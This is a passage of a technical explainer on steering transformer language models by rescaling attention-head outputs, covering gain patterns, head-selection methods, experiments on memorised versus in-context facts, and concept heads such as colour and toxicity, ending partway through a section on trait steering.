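# Steering a Transformer by Rescaling Attention Heads: Amplification, Attenuation and Mixed Schemes

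## What a gain on an attention head does

Attention heads are components of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Each head gathers information from earlier in the text and adds a vector (a list of numbers) to a running total, from which the model computes the next word. Rescaling a head means multiplying its vector by a chosen number, called the gain and written γ, while the model runs. A gain of 1 leaves the head unchanged, a gain above 1 amplifies it, and a gain between 0 and 1 attenuates it. A gain of 0 removes the head's contribution, which is called ablation, and a negative gain reverses the vector's sign. The model needs no retraining, so an operator can apply a gain to one request and drop it for the next. Researchers use gains to find out what heads do and to steer a model towards desired behaviour.

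### Inside an attention layer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each one. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for locating and changing the parts of a model, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write each layer as two additions. An attention layer adds its output to the stream, and then a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately, adds its own. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum, and we can ask how much of it came from any one head.

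An attention layer has multiple heads working in parallel, often a dozen or more. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream, using matrices learned in training: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the head scores each token up to that point by taking the dot product of its key with the current query. A softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights. The output projection, another learned matrix, converts this short average into a vector as wide as the residual stream.

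In the prompt "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to", a head that attends mostly to "Anne" from the last word can carry information about that name forward and so raise the probability that the model writes "Anne" next. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, and the values and output projection determine what it adds.

Write O_h for the vector that head h adds to the stream. An ordinary attention layer outputs the plain sum of these vectors. With gains, as Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) write it in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, the output becomes

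layer output = Σ γ_h · O_h, summed over all heads h in the layer.

Suppose a layer has two heads and the stream has only three numbers per position. On some prompt the first head produces (1, 2, 0) and the second (3, 0, 0). If the second head keeps its gain of 1, changing the gain on the first has these effects:

| Gain on the first head | First head's contribution | Layer output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | (1, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) |
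| 2 | (2, 4, 0) | (5, 4, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1, 0) | (3.5, 1, 0) |
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| −1 | (−1, −2, 0) | (2, −2, 0) |

If a positive second number favours "Anne" as the next word, only the first head provides that support. Doubling the head doubles the support, ablating it removes the support, and reversing its sign turns the support into equally strong opposition. The gain changes the direction of the sum because it changes the mixture of the two heads, but the proportions within the first head's own vector stay the same.

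Transformers also normalise the stream, which roughly means dividing the vector by its overall size to keep the numbers in a workable range. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, give the equations for GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open models, in which each attention or feed-forward layer receives a normalised copy of the stream. Say the stream held (0, 2, 7) before the layer described above. With both gains at 1 it becomes (4, 4, 7), which has length 9, and dividing by 9 gives about (0.44, 0.44, 0.78). With a gain of 2 on the first head it becomes (5, 6, 7), which normalises to about (0.48, 0.57, 0.67). The third number drops from 0.78 to 0.67 although neither head changed it. Amplifying one head therefore slightly shrinks everything else in the stream that the next layer receives. In a real model a single head's vector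 is usually small compared with the stream, so the shrinkage is much milder, but as Lu and colleagues note, the effects of a gain compound as later layers process the altered stream.

### Where the multiplication goes

Multiplying a head's value vectors, their average, or the head's final vector by the same gain gives the same result, because averaging the values and applying the output projection are both linear. Many recent models save memory by sharing a set of values among several heads, and in those models a gain on the values would affect the whole group. Most methods therefore multiply the average, just before the output projection. A fixed gain can also be built into the weights by multiplying the head's rows of the projection matrix, and the altered model then runs as fast as before.

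Changing a head's attention weights is different from applying a gain to its output. Suppose a head gives two earlier tokens scores of 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling the scores changes the weights to about 0.88 and 0.12, which moves attention from the second token to the first but keeps the total at 1. A gain of 2 on the head's output has the same effect as raising the original weights to 1.46 and 0.54, which doubles the total but keeps the ratio between the tokens the same. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) counts this as a drawback of gating the output, because it gives less control over how much any one token draws from any other.

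The fixed total also explains why some newer models are built with gates on their heads. As Kim, Shin and Park (2026) note in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, a head has to put its attention somewhere even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. Much of it lands on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues tried gates at several places in the attention layer, including the queries, keys, values and outputs. Kim and colleagues report that one of these, a gate on each head's output that is computed separately for every token and always lies between 0 and 1, cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model with one such gate per head. These gates are trained together with the rest of the network, which can adapt to them.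 Steering applies a gain to a network that was trained without it, so the success of built-in gates is weak evidence that the gain will do no harm.

The better-known way to steer a model at inference is to add a steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) runs the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of internal activations from the other at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the layer's input on a new prompt. Addition can change the direction of the activations as well as their size. In the example above, both heads output 0 in the third position, so no pair of gains can make the third number of the layer's output nonzero, but adding (0, 0, 2) does. The steering vector is also added at full strength whether or not it is relevant to the prompt, whereas a gain has no effect when the head's output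 is zero.

Stoehr and colleagues compared the two approaches on two artificial tasks, one about conflicting claims on capital cities and one built on sentences like the Anne and Tom prompt. They learned either a multiplier or an added vector for each of many locations in the model. The multipliers were about as good as the vectors at flipping the model between the right and wrong answers and at leaving unrelated tokens alone. They also required far fewer learned numbers. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, acting at one site per layer, the multipliers took 912 numbers and the vectors took 1,459,200. The vectors tended to do better on the training prompts but lost much of that advantage on new ones. This is decent evidence that a model often already contains the direction one needs, at least for tasks this simple. But these multipliers acted on the outputs of whole layers at particular token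 positions, which is coarser than picking out single heads.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, make a related argument for rescaling weights permanently. They prove that multiplying the rows of the output projection by positive numbers cannot give the layer new output directions, while LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small matrix to the weights, can. When they adapted five models to eight subject areas in turn, a version that also rescaled the feed-forward layers improved prediction on the earlier areas by 7 to 13%, while LoRA made it 18 to 36% worse. But in one typical run on GPT-2 Large with attention scaling alone, the learned multipliers all stayed between 0.94 and 1.06. A steering gain of 2 or 0 is a much larger change, and it can do harm even though it adds no new output directions.

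### Four gain patterns

A steering method has to assign a gain to every head, including the ones it ignores. Lu and colleagues sort the possibilities into four policies. For a layer of five heads, with 1.2 as the amplifying gain and 0.5 as the attenuating one, they look like this:

| Policy | Example gains | Heads left at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify-only | 1.2, 1.2, 1, 1, 1 | All that were not chosen |
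| Attenuate-only | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | All that were not chosen |
| Two-way | 1.2, 1.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | None |
| Mixed | 1.2, 1.2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Those in neither chosen group |

The two-way policy, which Lu and colleagues call bipolar scaling, requires the most knowledge because the operator must judge every head. The mixed policy lets the operator leave some heads unjudged. Lu and colleagues favour the amplify-only policy because a head outside the chosen set may have a useful function that nobody measured. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence against prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, learns to predict the gains instead of having them set by hand.

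### Choosing the heads

The selection method that needs the least computation ranks heads by attention mass, the share of a head's attention that falls on tokens of interest. It takes little more than running the model on suitable inputs. For a model that takes images, one can add up each head's attention to the image tokens and keep the heads above a threshold. Attention mass shows where a head gathers information, but not what the head adds to the residual stream or whether that addition matters. Zhang and colleagues warn that a later layer may cancel a component that looks prominent, and they recommend the method only for a first screening.

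Projection onto answer words multiplies the head's output vector by the same matrix that turns the final stream into word scores, showing which words the head promotes or suppresses. On sentences like the Anne and Tom prompt, this method helped Wang and colleagues (2023) identify heads that push towards the correct name and others, the "negative name movers", that push against it. Attention mass could easily fail to distinguish the two, as both may attend to the same name. The weakness of projection is that it assumes a head deep in the network uses the same coding as the final layer. It also captures only the direct route to the answer, so a head that works by supplying information to later heads can appear to have no effect.

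Trial ablation is more direct. One removes a head, runs the model on a test set and records the change in score. Putting a multiplier on every head for this purpose goes back to research on pruning, the removal of parts a network can do without. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) gave each head a mask variable, which is a gain restricted to 0 or 1. They used an English-to-French translation model and BERT, an early Google language model, which they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

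Michel and colleagues ablated the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, the half that processes the English text, one at a time. Only 8 ablations produced a statistically significant change, and 4 of those improved the translations. Even the largest change was small, a loss of 0.53 from a baseline of 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With 96 tests at the 1% level, one would expect about one significant result by luck, so the result for the four apparently harmful heads is tentative. The broader finding, that a trained model can do without most of its heads individually, is much firmer. When removing heads together, they could prune about 20% of all heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without a noticeable loss, but performance fell steeply beyond that. Some layers were also far more sensitive to pruning than others. Leaving only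 one head in the last layer that links the French output to the English input lowered the score by at least 13.5 BLEU points.

Trial ablation needs a separate run for every head, which is slow when a model has a thousand of them. For pruning across the whole network, Michel and colleagues therefore used a gradient. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts the desired text, and its derivative with respect to a head's gain says how fast the loss would change if one nudged that gain. By the chain rule,

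∂L/∂γ_h = O_h · ∂L/∂O_h, evaluated at γ_h = 1,

and one forward and one backward pass through the network supply it for all heads at once. If the derivative is −0.3, raising the gain from 1 to 1.1 should lower the loss by about 0.03, so turning the head up helps. A positive derivative favours turning it down. Michel and colleagues took the absolute value for each example before averaging, so that examples where a head helped would not offset examples where it hurt. That suits pruning, where the aim is to find heads that matter little in either direction. For steering it throws away the sign, which is the part one needs. The estimate is also local. The same derivative of −0.3 implies that ablating the head would raise the loss by 0.3, but going from 1 to 0 is a long way to follow a straight line on a curved surface, and Zhang and colleagues advise checking gradient rankings with actual interventions.

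All four methods usually score a head while the others stay at their normal strength. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead fitted gates between 0 and 1 to all of a model's heads at the same time. They used four models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and fitted each set of gates twice, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0. A head whose gate stays high under both pressures is facilitating, one whose gate stays low is interfering, and one whose gate follows the pressure is irrelevant to the task. By this test, 63.0% of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax tasks and 64.6% to commonsense questions. Many more heads were relevant to mathematics, with 52.6% facilitating.

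The labels were less stable than those averages suggest. Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting from ten random starting points, and 84.0% of heads came out as facilitating or interfering at least once. But at most 1.5% of heads in any model facilitated the syntax tasks every time, compared with 18.3% to 38.3% for mathematics. This is probably because several different subsets of heads can do the same job, so whether a given head is needed depends on which others are active. If so, scores that are correct for each head individually can still mispredict the effect of rescaling fifty heads together.

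## Turning one head up or down: memorised facts against the prompt

A language model can answer a factual question using facts stored in its weights during training or facts copied from the prompt, and the two sometimes disagree. An operator whose system looks up fresh documents will usually want the model to use the prompt, while an operator worried about false statements planted in those documents will want it to use the stored fact. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, showed that rescaling a single attention head can sometimes control which source the model uses, though far more easily in one direction than in the other.

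### The capital-city experiment

Each of their prompts states a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for that country's capital. Here London is the in-context answer and Warsaw is the memorised one. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals, plus a few alternative names, to make 62,992 prompts. Most of the experiments used Pythia-1.4b, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. With no heads rescaled, the model gave the in-context answer 26% of the time and the memorised answer 43%. Most of the remaining answers repeated the name of the country.

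To find heads worth rescaling, Yu and colleagues began with projection onto answer words. For each head they computed

d_h = O_h · u_Warsaw − O_h · u_London,

where O_h is again the head's output and u is the vector the model uses to score a given word. A positive d_h means that the head favours the memorised answer, and a negative one means that it favours the in-context answer. They did this on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the prompt. Then they rescaled the most promising heads and kept the one in each direction with the strongest effect. The memory head was 15.7, meaning head 7 in layer 15, and the in-context head was 19.14 (one of the paper's tables lists it as 19.12).

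This procedure selected heads only for the intended effect, so it could not reveal what else a head was doing. A different sample of prompts led to head 11.11 instead of 15.7, and rescaling 11.11 had a similar effect.

The best gain for the memory head was −0.7, which flipped 86% of the memorised answers to in-context ones on the tuning prompts. On the full set, the in-context share rose from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%), and the memorised share fell from 43% to 4%. Pythia-1.4b normally gives the memorised answer more often for countries that appear frequently in its training data, but with the memory head at −0.7 the rate hardly varied with frequency.

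A gain of −0.7 reverses the head's contribution. Suppose that on some prompt the head adds 3 to Warsaw's final score relative to London's. Ablation removes that 3, while a gain of −0.7 makes the head subtract 2.1 instead. That is a change of 5.1, or 1.7 times the effect of ablation. The 86% is therefore good evidence that the head's output direction can be used to steer the answer, but it overstates how much the unmodified model depends on the head. Sign reversal also appears in work on heads tied to concepts.

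The intervention also changed the form of the answers. Before it, 7,961 answers opened with "The capital of", the country's name and "is". Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92% of those went on to give the in-context city. An answer that opens this way has already repeated the start of the false statement, so copying the statement's last word is an easy continuation. Yu and colleagues suspect that turning down the memory head strengthens copying in general. If so, part of the effect comes from how the model starts its sentence rather than from weaker recall of Warsaw. About a third of the 60-point rise came from prompts on which the model had previously named neither city, which also suggests that weaker recall is not the whole explanation.

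Their other interventions did much less. Amplifying the in-context head raised in-context answers by only 12 points and cut memorised answers by about 20, so answers that were neither rose by about 8. Training frequency still influenced the results, and amplifying the head had little effect when the false capital was a well-known city. Memorised answers were even harder to increase. Amplifying the memory head raised them from 43% to 50%, and turning the in-context head down did no better.

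The success with head 15.7 was also narrow. Yu and colleagues multiplied the head's value and output matrices to get a single matrix that maps the head's input to its output, then split that matrix into its main directions. Many of these directions promoted place names and nationalities, such as "Naples", "Athens" and "Brazil", which suggests that the head supplies geographic information rather than a general signal for truth.

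They then tried the heads and gains that had steered the model on capitals, without retuning, on COUNTERFACT, a dataset of false statements on many subjects. One prompt says that Google developed the Apple A5 chip and asks the model to complete a similar sentence. The interventions made both memorised and in-context answers less common and invalid answers more common.

### Removing heads in groups

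Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, ablated many heads at once instead of tuning one. Their method, PH3, first scores every head by path patching, a form of trial intervention that isolates one head's direct contribution. To score a head's role in using the prompt, it takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every head.
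2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which a placeholder replaces the false capital, and record the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt once more, holding every head at its output from step 1 except the one under test, which gets its output from step 2.

The score is the resulting change in the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. The other heads are held fixed so that their reactions to the change don't affect the score. To measure a head's role in using memory, PH3 instead hides the country's name in the corrupted prompt. It then sets the gain to 0 for the heads that most hinder the desired answer, usually about 5% of the total, or 60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL.

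Jin and colleagues tested eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping only questions that a model answered correctly when the prompt didn't conflict with its memory. On questions about capitals, ablating heads to favour memory raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Ablating heads to favour the prompt raised the average share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Promoting memory was therefore no harder than promoting the prompt, unlike in Yu and colleagues' experiments with single heads.

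The method of choosing heads made a large difference. Jin and colleagues also ranked heads by a gradient score like the one Michel and colleagues used for pruning. Averaged over the eight models, ablating the heads chosen this way gave 72.1% memorised answers when the goal was to promote those, and 55.5% in-context answers when the goal was to promote those instead. In Pythia-12B, trying to promote the in-context answer cut its share from 40.3% to 19.6%. The score's failures are not surprising, because it discards the sign and mixes a head's own contribution with the influence of other heads.

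The selected heads were also less specific to capitals than head 15.7 had been. Jin and colleagues chose heads using only questions about capitals, then tested them on other questions. For official languages, LLaMA2-7B's share of memorised answers rose from 18.8% to 73.7%. For the country in which a city lies, GPT-J's share rose only from 54.0% to 58.9%. Some interventions had the opposite of the intended effect. When they ablated heads in OPT-1.3B to promote the in-context answer on questions about continents, the share of in-context answers fell from 80.8% to 44.1%.

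In a more practical test, the model received five retrieved passages with each general-knowledge question. Ablating 3% of heads improved recall (whether the output contains the correct answer) by an average of 4.8 points in three models. Ablating 5% helped less. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how ablation affects the model's original abilities, and that the ablated heads may have other functions.

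### Heads that serve both sources

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many heads do not have a fixed role as a "memory head" or "context head". They compared prompts containing one false sentence with prompts containing a persuasive paragraph built around the same falsehood. In Google's Gemma model, they took the four heads whose ablation most increased the probability of the in-context answer on the one-sentence prompts. On the paragraph prompts, ablating two of these four lowered this probability. For head 3 in layer 9, ablation raised it by 0.13 on the one-sentence prompts and lowered it by 0.17 on the paragraph prompts.

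Li and colleagues explain this with a theoretical two-layer model. Its second-layer head can copy a word from the prompt or recall a stored fact, depending on the first layer's output. They call this overlap a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, where "parametric" means stored in the weights. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training can produce such a head, but this toy case doesn't show how common such heads are. The reversals in Gemma are more direct evidence that a label given to a head based on one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

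This is also a problem when rescaling several heads together. On paragraph prompts, Gemma gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Ablating the most useful head raised it to 0.12, and ablating the top three raised it to 0.24. Ablating the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although ablating each of those heads alone had helped. Later heads receive the altered stream, so one of them may no longer do what made it worth ablating.

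Li and colleagues' remedy is a method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice". The first run leaves the model alone and saves the outputs of the chosen heads. The second run adds a scaled copy of each saved output to what the head now produces. The head's contribution becomes

O′_h + α · O_h,

where O_h is the saved output, O′_h is the output in the second run and α is the scaling factor. If nothing earlier in the network has changed, O′_h equals O_h and the formula reduces to an ordinary gain of 1 + α. An α of −1 would then be ablation, and an α of −2 would reverse the sign.

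The difference appears when O′_h has changed. In the vectors below, the first number is support for the memorised answer and the second is support for the in-context answer. Suppose a late head normally copies from the prompt and outputs (0, 3), but switches to recalling the fact and outputs (2, 0) once the operator has ablated an earlier head that fed it. Ordinary ablation of both heads leaves (0, 0). JuICE with α = −1 subtracts the saved output from the new one and gets (2, −3), which keeps the support for the memorised answer and also opposes the in-context answer.

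The method uses only four examples to select heads. It scores each head with a positive and a negative scaling factor and discards any head that lowers the average probability of the desired answer on any type of conflict. It then keeps the best five heads in smaller models or the best ten in larger ones. The resulting scheme is close to the mixed policy, but it may also reverse some heads. Li and colleagues chose the scaling factors on separate validation data.

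To promote memory, they selected heads using capitals alone, then tested them on questions about capitals and also athletes' sports, book authors, official languages, and company founders and headquarters. The table gives the average percentage of factually correct answers.

| Model and method | No conflict | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unmodified | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
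| Gemma, PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma, one-run version of JuICE | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2, unmodified | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2, PH3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2, one-run version of JuICE | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 2, JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

JuICE requires a second run of the model, but that run adds about 21 points over the one-run version on Gemma's paragraph prompts and 12 on Llama 2's. JuICE also worked in the other direction. On five datasets where the correct response was to follow the prompt, it raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% in Gemma and from 34.9% to 66.6% in Llama 2.

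The no-conflict column shows accuracy on plain questions with no false statement in the prompt, which Jin and colleagues did not test. In Gemma, ablation by PH3 lowered accuracy on these questions by 17 points, and accuracy on book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. Llama 2 lost only 2 points, so the damage depends heavily on the model. JuICE avoided this damage in both models. The check is narrow, because the plain questions test the same sort of fact recall and not, for instance, writing or arithmetic.

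### Newer models and different wordings

Most of these experiments used models that are now old and small. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated a related study of conflicts between facts and prompts and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B. A few specialised heads largely decided the outcome in the older models, but heads in Llama 3.1 were much less specialised. One head contributed heavily to the in-context answer, while several supported the memorised one. The original study's intervention, which multiplied attention weights rather than head outputs, was also ineffective on subjects that were rare in that study's dataset. Head 15.7 similarly failed outside geography.

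In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied conflicts between two stored facts. They trained models on contradictory facts, both about invented people (such as two universities for the same person) and about the real world. One intervention replaced a whole attention layer's output with that of a twin model that had never seen the contradiction. In Qwen3-4B, a newer open model, doing this at the best layer flipped 58.6% of answers about the invented people but only 27.4% of answers about real-world facts. Interventions on selected heads, including JuICE, generally did better than those on whole layers, but the gap between invented and real facts remained. Heads specialised for one of the two competing facts were far more common in the invented cases. Clean artificial tasks may therefore make head steering look easier than it is.

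The wording of the prompt also has a large effect. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the behavioural part of the capital-city experiment on 31 models, without rescaling any heads. They confirmed that larger models tend to give the memorised answer more often. But Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0.0% of the time with the original question format, and 95.0% of the time when they replaced the question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Every model family they tested except GPT-2 showed swings of more than 60 points. Since a few words can have as large an effect as the best gain on head 15.7, a head chosen on one template needs testing on others. This also makes the change in answer openings in Pythia-1.4b more important, because the opening words alone might account for much of the shift.

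### Why the two directions were unequal

In Pythia-1.4b, rescaling a single head could raise the share of in-context answers by 60 points, but the share of memorised answers by only about 7. The memorised share had room to rise further, since 57% of prompts had not produced the memorised answer to begin with. Missing knowledge does not explain the small gain either, since Fouilhé and colleagues report that models of at least 1.4 billion parameters correctly name 85% or more of the capitals when nothing in the prompt contradicts them.

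A better explanation is that copying an answer from the prompt takes fewer components than recalling it from memory. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, traced which components three models use for each task. Around 10 heads accounted for most of the effect when the answer came from the passage. Answers from memory involved more than 30 heads, and feed-forward layers mattered more consistently. Yu and colleagues had already suspected that these layers played a role, because earlier research places stored facts largely in them, and rescaling a head does not rescale them. Amplifying one memory head therefore strengthens only one of dozens of contributions. The in-context answer is already in the prompt, so weakening the memorised answer can be enough to make the model copy it.

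Steering vectors show a similar imbalance. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) computed a vector for the difference between prompts with irrelevant context and prompts with relevant context, then added it to the residual stream or subtracted it. A strength of 3 made models copy. Making them recall took a strength of 30, worked only when the vector was applied at the position of the false answer, and sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output text is. But they had instructed the models to copy the answer from the context whenever it was there, which must have made recall harder to induce. The tenfold difference is therefore weak evidence about how models behave without that instruction.

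Reversing one head was enough to defeat recall, which is surprising if dozens of heads support it. It was probably enough because the two answers started fairly close, at 43% to 26%, and because a negative gain makes the head push against the memorised answer as well as withdrawing its support. Turning down the in-context head, by contrast, left the other copying heads in place, and later parts of the network can also make up for a weakened head. On this reading, the imbalance comes from tuning a single head rather than from a general law about memory and context. That would explain why Jin and colleagues, who ablated dozens of heads at once, found memory as easy to promote as context.

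## Heads tied to a concept or a trait

The interventions on capital cities switched a model's output from one word to another. An operator may also want to change something broader, such as how often a model mentions colours, how offensive its text is, or whether it admits to being unsure. Two studies tried to do this by rescaling heads. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) made image captions mention colours much less or much more often. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to change humility and self-checking in two small models but failed.

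### How matching pursuit scores a head

Basile and colleagues choose heads with an extension of projection onto answer words. Plain projection handles one head output at a time. Matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing, looks for a small set of words whose vectors together account for what the head adds across a whole dataset. To score one head for colour, it works like this:

1. List colour words and take the vector that the model uses to score each one.
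2. Run the model on many inputs and record the head's output on each, averaged over the tokens.
3. For each word, take the dot product of its vector with every recorded output and add up the absolute values. Pick the word with the largest total.
4. Find the combination of the words picked so far that best reproduces the outputs, and subtract it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on what is left, typically for 50 rounds.
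6. Score the head by the share of the variation in its outputs that the chosen words reproduce.

Suppose the vector for "red" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "blue" is (0, 1, 0), and a head outputs (4, 0, 1) on one image and (0, 3, 1) on another. The outputs' components along "red" total 4 and those along "blue" total 3, so the algorithm picks "red" first and then "blue". Subtracting these components leaves (0, 0, 1) for each image. The sum of the squared lengths falls from 27 to 2, so the two colour words account for 25/27 of it, or 93%. For a head that outputs (1, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 3), the same two words account for only 7%. The first head therefore ranks higher for colour.

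When the algorithm uses the whole vocabulary instead of a word list, it shows what a head specialises in. In Mistral-7B, an open language model, it picked "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February" for one head and "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English" for another. Plain projection gave noisier results for the months head, including "Sunday" and "breakfast".

The score ignores sign, because step 3 uses absolute values and the combination in step 4 can have negative coefficients. A head that suppresses colour words can therefore score as highly as one that promotes them. The score also measures a share of the head's output, so a head with a small output made up entirely of colour directions can outrank one that has more effect on the colours in a caption. The procedure doesn't rescale any heads, so it establishes only a correlation between a head and a set of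 words.

### Colour words in image captions

The main test of rescaling in both directions used LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model built on Mistral-7B that also takes images. Basile and colleagues had it write one-sentence captions for photographs while they applied a gain of −1 or 5 to the top 8, 16 or 32 colour heads. They counted colour words and measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with that of captions written by people. The table gives both measures as percentages of their values in the unmodified model.

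| Heads rescaled | Colour words, gain −1 | CIDEr, gain −1 | Colour words, gain 5 | CIDEr, gain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27% | 96% | 153% | 99% |
| 16 | 18% | 91% | 139% | 92% |
| 32 | 14% | 80% | 244% | 89% |

The control experiment rescaled ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the selected set but none of the same heads. With 32 random heads, the median count of colour words was 121% at a gain of −1 and 96% at a gain of 5. The effect was therefore specific to the selected heads.

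About one colour word in seven survived even with 32 heads reversed, and amplifying 16 heads raised the number of colour words by only 39%, less than amplifying 8 did. These effects are smaller than Kadem and Zheng (2026) suggest in their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They write that the negative gain made the model omit colour descriptions "entirely" and that amplification produced outputs "saturated" with colour terms.

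Words for feelings were easier to control. Reversing 16 heads cut them to 10% with CIDEr at 98%, and amplifying 16 heads raised them nearly fivefold with CIDEr at 90%. Reversing 8 heads left 84% of number words, but reversing 16 left 10%.

Some loss of CIDEr is unavoidable, because captions written by people contain colour words too. A more serious problem is that neither measure directly tests whether a caption is true. When Basile and colleagues reversed the number heads, "Two men holding a large check" became "Man holding a check". This replaced a correct number with a wrong one, but it counted as a success under the keyword measure. Amplifying the same heads turned "Two women walking dogs on leashes" into "Three people walking two dogs on leashes", which has more number words but may have the wrong numbers.

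Changing the gain from 1 to −1 shifts a head's contribution by twice its original size, and changing it from 1 to 5 shifts it by four times. Basile and colleagues chose 5 after trying gains from 2 to 8 on 32 colour heads. As the gain rose, colour words increased smoothly and CIDEr slowly fell. They report no results for gains between 0 and 1, so their experiments at −1 are evidence about sign reversal rather than attenuation. Like the memory head experiment at −0.7, these experiments overstate how much the unmodified model depends on the heads.

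Results in other models were mixed. In LLaVA-NeXT-13B, reversing 32 heads cut colour words to 7% with CIDEr at 93%. In Gemma3-12B, reversing 8 heads cut colour words to 33%, but reversing 32 left them at 106% while CIDEr dropped to 68%. Reversing 32 random heads in Gemma3-12B cut CIDEr to 25% and colour words to 27%, presumably because the captions were largely incoherent. A low keyword count is therefore weak evidence of precise control unless the text is still good. Like Gemma3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best with 8 heads. Basile and colleagues point out that these two models have fewer heads in total, so 32 is a larger fraction. They also report only settings in which the selected heads kept CIDEr above half its normal value, which excludes the worst failures.

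### Countries, digits and toxic text

Basile and colleagues used the same method to find heads in Mistral-7B tied to country names. They selected the heads on one set of trivia questions and tested them on another, in which just over 6% of the answers were countries. Reversing 8 or more heads made the country answers noticeably worse, while the other answers got worse more slowly. Reversing heads chosen by plain projection hurt both groups about equally. Some damage to the other answers is expected, since a question may mention a country without having one as its answer.

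Image classification gave a clearer example of a latent function. Reversing the top 32 heads for handwritten digits cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy at classifying those digits to 12% of normal, while reversing random heads left it at 99%. But reversing heads chosen for digits also substantially reduced accuracy on traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. Even reversing 32 random heads cut accuracy on one set of satellite images to 74% of normal.

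To reduce toxicity, Basile and colleagues had another model, Llama 3.1, extract offensive words from Mistral-7B's responses. They used some of these words to select heads and held back the rest for testing. They then reversed the heads on two sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful text, and a separate classifier counted the toxic responses:

| Heads reversed | RealToxicityPrompts | Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity |
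|---|---|---|
| 8 selected | −17% | −17% |
| 16 selected | −33% | −32% |
| 32 selected | −34% | −51% |
| 32 chosen by plain projection | −29% | −32% |
| 32 random (median) | +13% | −5% |

The cut of 34–51% with 32 heads is therefore accurate, although plain projection came fairly close on the first set. The frequency of the words held back from selection also fell, to 72% of normal on the first set and 56% on the second. This is good evidence that the heads promote offensive language beyond the words on the list.

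However, Basile and colleagues report no measure of fluency or general ability for these runs. Incoherent text could pass as non-toxic, just as broken captions contained few colour words. The random controls make a general collapse less likely. So does the result for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which uses the same language model and still wrote reasonable captions with 32 heads reversed. But neither check used the toxicity heads. The first set of prompts also told the model not to say anything nice, so part of the drop in toxicity could come from the model following instructions less well.

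### Five attempts to change a trait

Sadasivan wanted small models to check their work and admit uncertainty. He first tried fine-tuning, which seemed to produce large improvements until a second check showed that they came from measurement errors. He then tried attenuating heads in Gemma 4 E2B, which has about 2.3 billion effective parameters, and Qwen3.5-0.8B.

The two traits were humility (hedging appropriately) and self-checking (verifying one's own answer). Another language model rated both traits in responses to questions about French cooking. Content quality meant factual accuracy on those questions and, for Qwen, also performance on a coding benchmark.

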